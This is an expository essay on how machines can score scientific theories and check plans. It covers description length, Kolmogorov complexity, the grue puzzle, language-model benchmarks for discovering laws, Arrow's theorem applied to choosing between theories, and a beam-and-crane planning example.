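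Suppose a coin lands heads 80 times in 100 tosses. If the theory is that the coin is fair, each toss takes one bit to send, for a total of 100 bits. If the theory is that heads come up 80% of the time, each head takes 0.32 bits and each tail 2.32, for a total of 72.2 bits. The sender must also state the 80%, but only as precisely as 100 tosses can determine it. That is roughly one part in √100, or ten, and picking one of ten values takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. A third theory is the full list of results, which leaves no results to send separately.

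| Theory | Bits for the theory | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Heads come up 80% of the time | 3.3 | 72.2 | 75.5 |
| The exact list of 100 results | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The list fits perfectly but saves no bits, while the biased coin saves 24.5. With 55 heads, the biased coin would have needed 102.6 bits in total, so the fair coin would score better. But with 550 heads in 1,000 tosses, the biased coin again scores better, needing 997.8 bits compared with 1,000 for the fair coin. *Symbolically regressing dark matter halo profiles using weak lensing (2026)*, which ranks formulas for clouds of dark matter in this way, notes more generally that the balance between accuracy and simplicity depends on the strength of the data.

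*Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) shows that the theory with the shortest description is also the most probable, provided that the bits spent on stating each theory reflect how plausible it was beforehand. On that assumption, 24.5 bits correspond to odds of more than 20 million to one.

Some systems cite this principle without counting bits. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) describes a program that explains its observations as a series of steps and scores each explanation by multiplying its error by a fixed factor for every step. If the factor is 1.1, an extra step has to reduce the error by at least 9% to be worth including. The designers choose that factor, so they set the trade-off between error and number of steps, which description length was supposed to determine.

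### The shortest program

The coin example compared three theories that somebody had already thought of. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently defined a measure that applies to every theory a computer can express. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. The first million binary digits of π look random, but a program of a few thousand bits can print them, so their complexity is low. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits.

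No program can calculate K(x) for every x. If one could, a second program could use it to calculate the complexity of each string in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. This second program, including the part that calculates K, might be 50,000 bits long. It would then print a string that, by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

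A machine can approach K(x) from above by running all programs with McCarthy's interleaving and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. But a shorter program that is still running might print x later. Finding a short program that prints the data therefore proves that they have a short description, but there is no general way to prove that they have no shorter one.

Desmond's method avoids the problem by searching a limited language. It generates every formula of up to about ten symbols from operations that the user selects, and finds the one with the smallest description length. This takes about 200 processor-hours. In one test, Desmond gave the method and five other search programs 100,000 points from a bell curve without identifying the curve. The method found the formula in a seven-symbol form. Only one of the other programs found it, in an eleven-symbol form.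 The method is guaranteed to find the formula with the smallest description length only among those within the length limit. Because the work grows exponentially with length, much faster computers would raise that limit by only about one symbol.

### Green and grue

The length of a theory depends on the language used to state it. In Desmond's formula, an expression with k symbols of n different kinds takes k log₂ n bits. If the language includes the tangent function, tan(x) takes 2 bits. If it has only sine, cosine and division, the same function is written sin(x)/cos(x), which takes 10 bits.

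In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how serious this dependence can be. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined in 2030.

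Which theory is shorter depends on the vocabulary they are written in. In English, the definition of "grue" has to mention a date, since it means green if examined before 2030 and otherwise blue. But suppose some people grow up with "grue" and with "bleen", which means blue if examined before 2030 and otherwise green. They would need a date to define "green", which in their words means grue if examined before 2030 and otherwise bleen.

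Goodman's answer was that "green" is entrenched, meaning people have often used it in successful predictions. This explains why people trust the word, but it assumes that past success will continue, and the puzzle was when to expect that. Others answer that a device for sorting green from blue needs only a light sensor, while one for sorting grue from bleen also needs a clock. That is a good reason to prefer "green" if we already know how sensors work, but we learned that by induction too.

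The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of programming language can affect a string's complexity. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that the complexity of any string in A differs from its complexity in B by at most c bits. This is because a program in one language can run in the other if it comes with an interpreter, and the same interpreter works for every program. If the data run to billions of bits and c is 10,000, the choice of language hardly matters.

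With small amounts of data, the theorem gives almost no protection. The two coin theories differ by 24.5 bits, and an interpreter can easily take thousands, so some language will reverse their order. More emeralds won't help before 2030, because both theories predict the same colour for each one and any difference in length comes entirely from the vocabulary. Someone has to choose the language, and it is sensible to do so before seeing the data, so that nobody can invent a word that makes a favourite theory short. A machine can then apply the criterion.

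### Predictions made in advance

The first emerald examined in 2030 will refute at least one of the two theories. Such a prediction is a harder test than agreement with known data because nobody can adjust the theory to fit a result they haven't seen. If 1,024 people each write down a different sequence of ten coin tosses, one of them has to be right. If that person then predicts the next ten tosses, the chance of being right again is one in 1,024.

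Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) uses Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity, to illustrate the difference between explaining a known result and predicting a new one. The theory accounted for an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds (a little over a hundredth of a degree) per century, which astronomers had known about for decades. It also predicted that starlight passing near the Sun would bend twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gave, and astronomers confirmed this during an eclipse in 1919. The column still calls the Mercury result very good, because Einstein had adjusted nothing to get it. The important question is therefore whether the theory could have been adjusted to fit the result, and a prediction made in advance shows outsiders that it could not.

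Prediction can't distinguish between theories that agree about everything anyone can observe. Newton recognised that no mechanical experiment would show whether the whole solar system is at rest or moving at a constant speed in a straight line. More often, theories disagree only about observations that no one can make yet. Physicists have several frameworks for quantum gravity, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experimental evidence that favours one over the others.

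In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran added a new approach, developed with GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the approach reproduces the known formula for the entropy of black holes and gives Einstein's equations at low energies. A wrong theory could have failed these checks, but passing them doesn't show that this theory is better than any rival that also passes.

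### Blaming another assumption

A failed prediction doesn't always refute the theory that led to it. In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a theory predicts an observation only together with auxiliary assumptions, for example about the instruments or about which bodies are present. If the predicted observation doesn't happen, either the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to all of our knowledge, and it is now known as the Duhem–Quine problem.

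In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers blamed the assumption that they knew all the planets, calculated where another one should be, and found Neptune there. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* recounts that they also attributed the drift in Mercury's orbit to a hidden planet, which they called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

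A prediction's apparent success can also depend on a bad assumption. Cornelio and colleagues recall that in 1924 Walter Sydney Adams announced a confirmation of another effect predicted by general relativity, the reddening of light by gravity. Both the measurements and the theoretical assumptions behind them were flawed, and critics used the episode against Einstein for decades.

Scientists usually address this problem by testing the auxiliary assumption separately. Astronomers saw Neptune through a telescope. Repeated searches for Vulcan found nothing, though there is no fixed rule for when to stop such a search. A machine can penalize a theory that adds a planet to fit the data by counting the bits needed to describe the planet's orbit and mass as part of the theory's length. Neptune justified the extra length because it explained many observations of Uranus and could itself be observed.

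### Machines that look for equations

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent trial of these scores in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*. They collected 118 problems from six disciplines, with about 8 million data points and the formulas scientists had published for them. Fourteen language models each had to submit a formula, and could write programs to analyse the data.

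In one half of the trial, the models worked with real data and were scored separately on fit and validity. Fit means accuracy on data that the models had not seen. A formula scores 0.5 for fit if it is as accurate as the best published formula, and 0.75 if it has half that formula's error. Validity is the share of requirements from the scientific literature, such as behaving sensibly at extreme values, that the formula meets. A formula that stores a table of answers, like the list of coin tosses, gets zero for validity.

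GPT-6 did best, with a validity of 83% and an average fit of 0.51, which roughly equals that of the best published formulas. But a better fit was only a weak sign of a more valid formula. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was more valid in 53.6% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Ties in validity counted as half, which pulls the figure towards 50%, but it reached only 66.4% even when the difference in fit was large. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula had a peak that does not exist in nature.

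In the other half, the models experimented on a simulator that obeyed a hidden law, a published formula with new terms added. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42% of the problems, and the fourteen models averaged 12% to 13%. One law described how light weakens as it passes through a substance. All the models recovered the published part of it, but none found the added terms.

Huang and colleagues also prompted the models for each published formula before showing them any data. Eleven of the formulas were recalled by all fourteen models, and 46 by none. Recalling the formula helped a model recover the published part of a hidden law but made almost no difference to recovering the whole law. On real data, the models beat the published formula in 36% of the problems where none of them recalled it, and in 12% of those where all did. Recalling a formula may have led the models to search less,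 but famous formulas may also be harder to improve.

Exact recovery was even rarer in an earlier test of other search methods. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports exact recovery rates below 10% on 128 problems in physics, biology, chemistry and materials science. The two tests used problems and methods too different for their results to show a trend.

A model can also learn regularities without finding the law behind them. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), it produced a different, wrong law for each system. A score based on description length would penalize this result, because a single law for all the systems has to be stated only once. Mullainathan argues for scoring theories on simplicity and how much they explain,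 as well as on accuracy.

In *Beyond Equation Search*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) think that most systems score the wrong object, a particular equation instead of the conjecture it expresses. For example, a scientist may conjecture that a reaction's growth slows as the available sites on a catalyst fill up. Both y = 10x/(10 + x) and y = 5(1 − e^(−0.2x)) express this idea. They differ by only about 1% up to x = 2, but the first levels off at 10 and the second at 5. A measurement at x = 100 could rule out one of them, and the conjecture would survive. Hu and colleagues note that Copernicus's Sun-centred model at first predicted no better than its rivals, and that Kepler later improved it by changing the shapes of the orbits.

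In Hu and colleagues' system, SCOPE, several AI agents pursue separate conjectures. Before each experiment, an agent must state what result it expects and what would count against the prediction. A program then marks the prediction as supported, refuted or inconclusive. On 60 problems about missing terms in simulated physical systems, SCOPE recovered equations more accurately than the methods it was compared with. Stating the criteria in advance gives an agent less freedom to adjust its theory afterwards, though it can still blame an auxiliary assumption.

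Results in physics also depend heavily on whether a problem comes with an answer. The Russian-language report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished research problems that would each take a leading expert almost a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49. In several cases, physicists first marked its answer wrong, then found the mistake in their own solution. The problem it missed asked for a differential equation that produces a given curve, and the wording left the answer ambiguous.

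*FrontierPhysics (2026)* tests agents on whole research projects instead, from reading the literature to writing the paper. It has 56 tasks, and none of the 26 set-ups tested passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts (27%). A review of the agents' work attributed the low pass rates mainly to insufficiently rigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition.

### A model trained up to 1911

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of whether AI can invent a scientific theory of the highest rank. He would train a system on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) reports that he calls this the Einstein Test. According to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026), he would take success as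 proof of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with all human cognitive abilities.

A more detailed protocol with the same name also covers other breakthroughs. Experts choose a historical discovery and assemble what people knew before it. The system may ask for experiments, and the experts supply the results if the techniques of the time allowed them. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or supersedes it. For general relativity, a machine could do much of the comparison, since the correct equations are known. The test is a well-defined problem in McCarthy's sense only because those equations have already been found. A new theory of quantum gravity could not be checked this way, because there is no known answer to compare it with.

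Knowledge from after the cutoff would spoil the test, and it is hard to keep out. For *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained a language model on English text from before 1931 and used a program to filter out anachronisms. The trained model still contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Some documents are misdated, and old books may have modern introductions or footnotes. The software that transcribes scanned pages can also insert modern facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model of London texts from 1800 to 1875 whose output included "Digitized by Google". In the 1911 test, one stray footnote on Einstein's explanation of gravity by the curvature of space and time could give away the central idea.

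The question given to a system can also leak the answer. Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it evidence that had puzzled physicists of the period. According to 张, Hla also told it about Einstein's thought experiment with an accelerating lift, which was a starting point for general relativity. The model mostly failed, though it once suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta.

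Such failures are weak evidence about AI in general, because these models are much less capable than current ones. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance of training on human ones, for the same amount of computing. Their model was also trained mainly on English text, while much of the physics Einstein relied on was in German.

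Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models could not pass such a test by looking for the shortest account of the data. Around 1911 the data gave almost no reason to replace Newton's theory. Writing down Mercury's unexplained 43 arcseconds takes six bits, and a new theory of gravity takes many more. Newton's theory with a correction for Mercury would therefore have had the shorter description, although it would have wrongly predicted the deflection of starlight measured during the 1919 eclipse.

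This argument treats the astronomical measurements as the only data. A scorer that covered all of physics would also have had to count the contradiction between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Zahavy concedes that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but says finding them is the hard part. Einstein had already published the most important one, that gravity and acceleration have the same effects, in 1907. A model trained on everything up to 1911 would have it in its training data, so even a clear pass would not test Zahavy's main claim.

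### More hypotheses than anyone can check

The time needed to produce a plausible theory used to limit how many there were. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that this effort worked as a rough filter, and that AI has removed much of it without making checking correspondingly easier. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* describes a small example in which a researcher let ChatGPT and Claude choose a topic in high-energy physics and write a paper together. The models finished a draft within hours, and people then spent weeks checking it.

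Testing many more hypotheses also makes each positive result less trustworthy. Suppose a quick test passes 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, 125 pass, and 80 of those are true. If AI increases the total to 10,000 but the number of true ones only doubles, 650 pass, and 160 of those are true. That is 80 more true hypotheses than before, but about three-quarters of those that pass are now false, and separating them from the true ones takes slower and more expensive tests.

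Better AI could help with the sorting. Ma doubts that this will be enough, because careless or dishonest authors can keep using worse systems, and each paper needs its own check while one improvement in writing speeds up every paper. The second reason is weakened by the fact that one improvement in a checking program also applies to every paper. But Ma cites tests in which current programs miss many of the significant errors in scientific manuscripts.

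Huang and colleagues measured a related weakness by having a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, attempt each problem several times and choose among its own answers. Going from five attempts to twenty raised the best scores among its answers by 4.5 points out of 100 for fit and 5.3 for validity, but the scores of the answers it chose rose by less than two points. Stronger models seem to choose better. Within a single attempt, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 lost only 0.03 to 0.04 in fit by not submitting the best formula they had tried, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 0.14.

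Ma proposes that researchers publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. A reader or a program could then check one link at a time instead of reconstructing the argument from prose. The blueprint would also list the auxiliary assumptions that might have caused a prediction to fail. Testing those assumptions would still take just as long, and for a theory of gravity it can require building a new instrument or waiting for an eclipse.

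## Whether several standards can be combined into one verdict on a theory

People sometimes have to decide which of two theories of gravity to work on, teach or fund before any observation can distinguish them. They usually have several standards to go by, and these can conflict, since the simpler theory may explain less. A program that ranks theories needs a rule for combining such mixed results into a single ranking.

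### Kuhn's five criteria

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science who made "paradigm" a common word, doubted that scientists could agree on such a rule. Kuhn (1972), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, listed five features of a good theory:

- Accuracy: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories about related parts of nature.
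- Scope: its consequences extend far beyond what it was first meant to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads to new phenomena, or to unnoticed relationships among known ones.

Kuhn thought scientists share these criteria and should use them. But each one is imprecise, so two scientists can apply it differently to the same case. The criteria also conflict, and scientists who weigh them differently will choose different theories without being irrational.

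His main example was the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, with the Sun there. Neither was clearly more accurate until Kepler revised Copernicus's system, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time relied on a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall and water pumps work. Which system was simpler depended on what one counted. Predicting a planet's position took about as much calculation in either. But Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the general pattern of the motions, such as why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, while Ptolemy needed two. Kepler and Galileo cared greatly about this second kind of simplicity, but an astronomer who mainly calculated positions had more reason to care about the amount of calculation.

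### Criteria as voters

Kuhn's claim was that there are many acceptable rules and no neutral way to choose among them. The philosopher Samir Okasha considered a worse possibility, that there are none. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories from best to worst, with ties allowed. A rule takes these rankings and returns an overall ranking. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow had proposed four conditions for rules that combine people's preferences, and Okasha argues that each is also reasonable for theories:

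- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns an overall ranking, however the criteria rank the theories.
- Weak Pareto: a theory that beats another on every criterion ranks above it overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two theories depends only on how the criteria rank those two, and not on how they rank a third.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no criterion such that a theory that does better on it always ranks higher overall.

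An obvious rule is to compare the theories in pairs and let the majority of criteria decide. Suppose three criteria rank theories A, B and C as follows:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | A | B | C |
| Accuracy | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Suppose theory A beats theory B on simplicity and scope, B beats theory C on simplicity and accuracy, and C beats A on accuracy and scope. If winning on two of the three standards makes a theory better, the comparisons form a cycle, so there is no overall ranking and no best theory.

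Awarding points for each place avoids cycles but violates independence. Suppose a first place earns two points and a second place one. If three of Kuhn's criteria give the order A, B, C and the other two give B, C, A, then B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If C then turns out to be worse than A on the last two criteria, their order becomes B, A, C, and A wins by 8 to 7, although the order of A and B is the same as before on every criterion.

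Arrow proved that no rule of this kind meets all four conditions when there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of voters. If rational choice requires all four, and the criteria supply only rankings, nobody can choose rationally among three or more theories.

The theorem doesn't show how often a rule will fail. Three criteria can rank three theories in 216 ways without ties, and majority comparison produces a cycle in only 12 of them, though cycles become more common as the number of theories grows. Marcoci and Nguyen (2017), in *Scientific rationality by degrees*, argue that the threat to science depends on treating rationality as all or nothing, and propose a notion of rationality that comes in degrees. Bradley (2013), in *Rational theory choice*, also avoids Okasha's conclusion by revising what rationality requires. One could, for example, reject only those theories that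 a rival beats on every criterion. This rule is safe but often unhelpful, and it would reject nothing in the example above.

The imprecision that Kuhn described can also break a cycle. If a second reasonable reading of scope puts A ahead of C, then A beats both rivals. If instead simplicity is the ambiguous criterion, and its second reading puts B ahead of A, then B beats both rivals. A scientist can escape the cycle by reinterpreting a criterion, but the winner depends on which criterion is reinterpreted. Okasha would instead split an ambiguous criterion, so that ease of calculation and number of circles count as separate criteria. This removes the ambiguity but counts simplicity twice.

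### Giving up a condition

Majority comparison meets all four conditions when there are only two theories, and Kuhn's examples all have two. But scientists often have to choose among more than two. For example, a correlation between x and y may mean that x causes y, that y causes x, or that something else causes both.

Another option is to accept a dictator. A strict empiricist could rank theories by their fit with the data and use the other criteria only to break ties. Okasha's main objection is that measurements contain errors, so the theory that fits best may be fitting the errors too, like the polynomial that passes through all ten points and misses the eleventh. Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, discusses the philosopher Marcel Weber's proposal to make fruitfulness the dictator, which Weber defends by arguing that science need not weigh all criteria equally. Stegenga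 points out that the non-dictatorship condition allows unequal weights and excludes only those so unequal that one criterion decides every case.

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, rejects unrestricted domain, the requirement that a rule for combining rankings handle every possible combination of them. A voter could have preferred a different candidate, but new data can't change which of two theories is simpler. Only the ranking by fit depends on the data. Morreau illustrates this with a model of seven theories ranked by fit and simplicity. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways, counting ties, so an unrestricted rule would have to handle more than two billion pairs of rankings, but at most 511 of those pairs can occur in the model.

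Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepted that some criteria are probably fixed in this way, but replied that an impossibility result can hold even for a much smaller set of inputs. He also reported that the economist John Weymark had found a rule that meets the remaining conditions when there are two criteria, one of them fixed, and no ties. One such rule puts the simplest theory first, whatever the data, and ranks the others by fit. No scientist would want this rule, so meeting Arrow's conditions isn't enough to make a rule sensible.

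This rule is odd because it lets the simplest theory beat a rival that fits better but doesn't do the same for the second simplest. Morreau also considers rules that treat all theories alike, giving the same verdict whenever the criteria rank two pairs in the same way. A program that has to score theories nobody has proposed yet would need to work roughly like this. Morreau proves that the impossibility then returns, provided that the theories and data are varied enough. The case of two criteria without ties shows why:

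1. When one theory is simpler and the other fits better, the rule must always favour the simpler one, always favour the better-fitting one, or always declare a tie.
2. The first option makes simplicity a dictator, and the second does the same for fit.
3. Under the third option, suppose the order is X, Z, Y for simplicity and Y, X, Z for fit. The rule declares X and Y tied, and Y and Z tied, so X and Z must be tied as well.
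4. But X is both simpler than Z and a better fit, so X must rank higher, which is a contradiction.

Morreau leaves open whether real theories are varied enough for this result to matter. He also sees nothing unscientific in weighing fit and simplicity differently in ecology and in physics, though he expects similar cases within one field to get the same treatment.

### Amounts instead of rankings

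All these results assume that the rule receives only rankings, which show that one theory fits better than another but not by how much. Okasha's preferred way around the impossibility comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that it disappears if the rule can use amounts and compare them across voters, which here are the criteria. Knowing the size of the gaps between theories on each criterion separately is not enough.

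Statisticians already use such rules to choose between models. One is the Akaike criterion, which gives a model the score L − k. Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, and L is the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of the model assigns to the data. A straight line, y = a + bx, has two parameters, and a parabola, y = a + bx + cx², has three. If L is −20 for the line and −18.5 for the parabola, the scores are −22 and −21.5, so the parabola scores higher. If L were −19.5 for the parabola, its score would be −22.5 and the line would score higher. In both cases the line ranks first on simplicity and the parabola ranks first on fit, but the verdict changes with the size of the gap in fit. Description length combines the two standards in a similar way, measuring both in bits.

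Okasha acknowledges that this escape from Arrow's theorem brings back Kuhn's problem, because many different rules can use the amounts. The Bayesian information criterion, another common formula, subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of data points for each parameter. With 100 points, the penalty is about 2.3 per parameter instead of 1. The line then scores −24.6 and the parabola −25.4, so the line ranks higher, although the parabola ranked higher under the Akaike criterion on the same data.

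Stegenga doubts that such rules cover much of science. In the 1940s biologists debated whether genes consist of protein or DNA, and neither theory had any parameters to count. We may never be able to do more than rank theories by fruitfulness. Even fit depends partly on convention. Suppose one theory misses each of four measurements by 2 units, while another misses one by 3 and gets the rest exactly right. The sum of the squared errors is 16 for the first theory and 9 for the second, so the second fits better. If the errors are raised to the fourth power instead, the sums are 64 and 81, and the first fits better. A Bayesian multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability the theory gives to the evidence, and could let simplicity and scope determine the prior. But Stegenga objects that this still requires combining several criteria into one number, which was the original problem.

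Okasha largely agreed that the escape works only in some cases, but he denied that the criteria must share a scale. If each has a natural zero and no negative values, comparing percentages is enough. Suppose one theory is 15% more accurate than another but has 10% less scope. Multiplying accuracy by scope ranks the first theory higher, because 1.15 × 0.90 is 1.035, while multiplying accuracy by the square of scope ranks it lower, because 1.15 × 0.81 is about 0.93.

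### Grades

*Evaluating Competing Theories via a Common Language of Qualitative Verdicts* (Gaertner and Wüthrich, 2015) proposes a method that works even when there is nothing to count. A scientist grades each theory on each criterion, from "very high" to "insufficient". The method converts the grades to equally spaced numbers and chooses the theory with the highest total. The requirements for a grade can differ between criteria, but "sufficient" must have the same value on all of them. Gaertner and Wüthrich think a scientist's project, such as building a more efficient engine, gives these grades a meaning that rankings lack. Their rule satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions rewritten for scores.

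Their own example shows that the number of grades can affect the result. Anna and Peter agree that theory 1 is better on one criterion and theory 2 on the other two. Anna uses the grades "high" (3 points), "sufficient" (2) and "insufficient" (1). She gives theory 1 one "high" and two "insufficient", and theory 2 one "insufficient" and two "sufficient", so both total 5. Peter uses only "high" (2 points) and "insufficient" (1). He gives theory 2 a "high" wherever Anna gave it a "sufficient", so theory 2 wins by 5 to 4.

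In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) keeps the grades but does not convert them into numbers, since he thinks such numbers would be arbitrary. He adapts results about elections to show that infinitely many rules meet eight conditions similar to Arrow's. A ninth condition limits the effect of a mistaken or exaggerated grade. No rule meets it for every pair of theories, but exactly one meets it for pairs whose strengths are opposed on all criteria. This rule, Majority Judgment, compares the theories' median grades. If the medians are equal, it compares the pairs of grades on either side of them. It prefers the higher pair or, if neither is clearly higher, the pair whose grades are closer together.

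Boyer-Kassem imagines the grades that an astronomer might have given around 1600:

| Theory | Accuracy | Consistency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Good | Good | Fair |
| Copernicus | Good | Bad | Very Good |

Both medians are Good. Ptolemy's other grades are Good and Fair, while Copernicus's are Very Good and Bad. Ptolemy wins because his grades are closer together, but Copernicus wins if simplicity counts double. The theorem therefore singles out a way of combining the grades, but the scientist still has to choose the weights. It also doesn't settle how to combine the grades of several scientists. Boyer-Kassem gives an example in which the winner depends on whether one first works out each scientist's overall verdict or the group's grade on each criterion.

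### What could justify the weights

Kuhn came to call his criteria "values". The philosopher John Norton argues in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, a chapter of his book *The Material Theory of Induction*, that this was a mistake. People can legitimately hold different values and pursue them for their own sake, but criteria for choosing theories are a means of getting closer to the truth, and whether they work depends on the world. A community that judged theories by astrological signs would be misled. Norton complains that Kuhn discusses how scientists weigh their criteria without asking whether the criteria lead to true theories.

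Norton thinks simplicity supports a theory only as a stand-in for facts about the subject. The planets, for example, seem to wobble in step because we watch them from a moving Earth. Copernicans could work out the Earth's motion from one planet and test it against the others, while Ptolemy's system left the match as a coincidence. On his account, the smaller number of circles in Copernicus's system mattered because it reflected a common cause.

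Norton's argument implies that a weight can be wrong, and in statistics this is often true. The Akaike penalty of 1 per parameter is an estimate, under certain assumptions, of how much a model's fit to its own data overstates its fit to new data. The Bayesian information criterion is instead meant to approximate how probable each model is. The statistician who chose the parabola and the one who chose the line may therefore have had different aims. Once they agree on an aim and the assumptions, they can calculate the weight. If the aim is prediction, they can also test the weight by using each rule to choose models from part of the data and checking how well those models predict the rest.

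This is much harder to do for the choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus. The shared wobble was good evidence that the Earth moves, but that doesn't show how much it should have counted against the loss of the only available explanation of falling stones. There is no large set of similar choices on which to test a weight. Philosophers also disagree about which criteria to include, and leaving one out gives it a weight of zero. Stegenga notes that Bas van Fraassen's list includes elegance and Helen Longino's includes applicability to human needs.

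Any of these rules can still serve as a machine-checkable criterion, because once people supply the grades or measurements and the weights, a program can apply the rule and will always return the same result. Huang and colleagues avoided choosing weights in their trial of language models by scoring fit and validity separately, but that leaves no overall winner when one formula fits better and another is more valid. Someone who wants a single verdict has to choose a weight. They can defend that choice with a calculation or a record of successful predictions when fitting a curve to noisy data, but for a new theory of gravity they may have little more than their own judgement of what matters most.

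## Checking an engineering plan

Engineers usually want to know whether something that hasn't been built yet will work, according to accepted theories. A machine can help answer this once people have given it constraints (requirements written as conditions on measurable quantities), a list of what each step of the work requires and changes, and a model that predicts how the result will behave.

### A crane and a beam

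Suppose the plan is to put a steel beam across a 4-metre opening and place a heavy machine on it. Each step can be written as an action with preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and effects, the facts it changes. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described actions this way in 1971, while developing a planning program for a robot.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the beam | On the ground; crane attached | In place; no longer on the ground |
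| Bolt both ends | In place | Bolted |
| Unhook the crane | Bolted; crane attached | Crane no longer attached |
| Load the beam | Bolted; crane not attached | Loaded |

At the start, the beam is on the ground with the crane attached. A checker goes through the plan in order, checks that each action's preconditions hold, and updates the facts after each action. It accepts "lift, bolt, unhook, load". It rejects "lift, unhook, bolt, load" at the second step, because the beam isn't bolted yet.

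The time needed to check a plan grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a plan is a certificate that someone can reach the goal. But a plan can be very long. The Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Deciding whether a plan exists can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

The check also depends on the table being complete. If its author forgets that the crane must hold the beam until it is bolted, the checker will accept the plan "lift, unhook, bolt, load". A real beam would fall once unhooked, but the table has no entry for falling, so the beam stays in place in the model.

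The model for the finished beam is a textbook formula. If the beam rests on a support at each end and carries a load P at the centre of a span L, the largest bending moment is M = PL/4. A load of 10 kN, the weight of about a tonne, on a 4-metre span gives 10 kN·m. Dividing this by the section modulus S, which measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending, gives the stress in the outermost steel. If S is 100 cm³:

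σ = M/S = 10,000 N·m ÷ 0.0001 m³ = 100 MPa

The limit is 160 MPa, so the beam passes, and it would pass with any load up to 16 kN. This check leaves out a great deal:

- The supports may differ from the ones in the formula. If one end is built into a wall and the other hangs free, the same load at the centre produces 200 MPa.
- The load may arrive suddenly. If the crane lets go of the machine just as it touches the beam, the stress can briefly reach about twice its steady value, which is again 200 MPa.
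- The beam may sag too much. If it is 16 cm deep and symmetrical, it will sag by about 8 mm. The highway limit of 1/800 of the span would allow only 5 mm.
- A slender beam can twist and buckle sideways at a stress well below the limit.
- Rust and repeated loading weaken steel over the years.
- The bolts or the wall may fail before the beam does, or the supplier may deliver the wrong grade of steel.

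Engineers have a check for each of these, and building codes contain many more. But no program can confirm that the list of checks is complete. Simon's architect had the same problem when designing the house.

### Proof against a specification

Browsers protect web traffic with code that does arithmetic on very large numbers, and this code has to be fast and correct. Programmers used to write the fastest versions by hand, and their mistakes sometimes weakened security. Fiat Cryptography is a specialized compiler that translates readable code for this arithmetic into efficient code. It has a machine-checkable proof that the code it produces always computes the right mathematical function. All the major browsers now use it to build parts of their security libraries.

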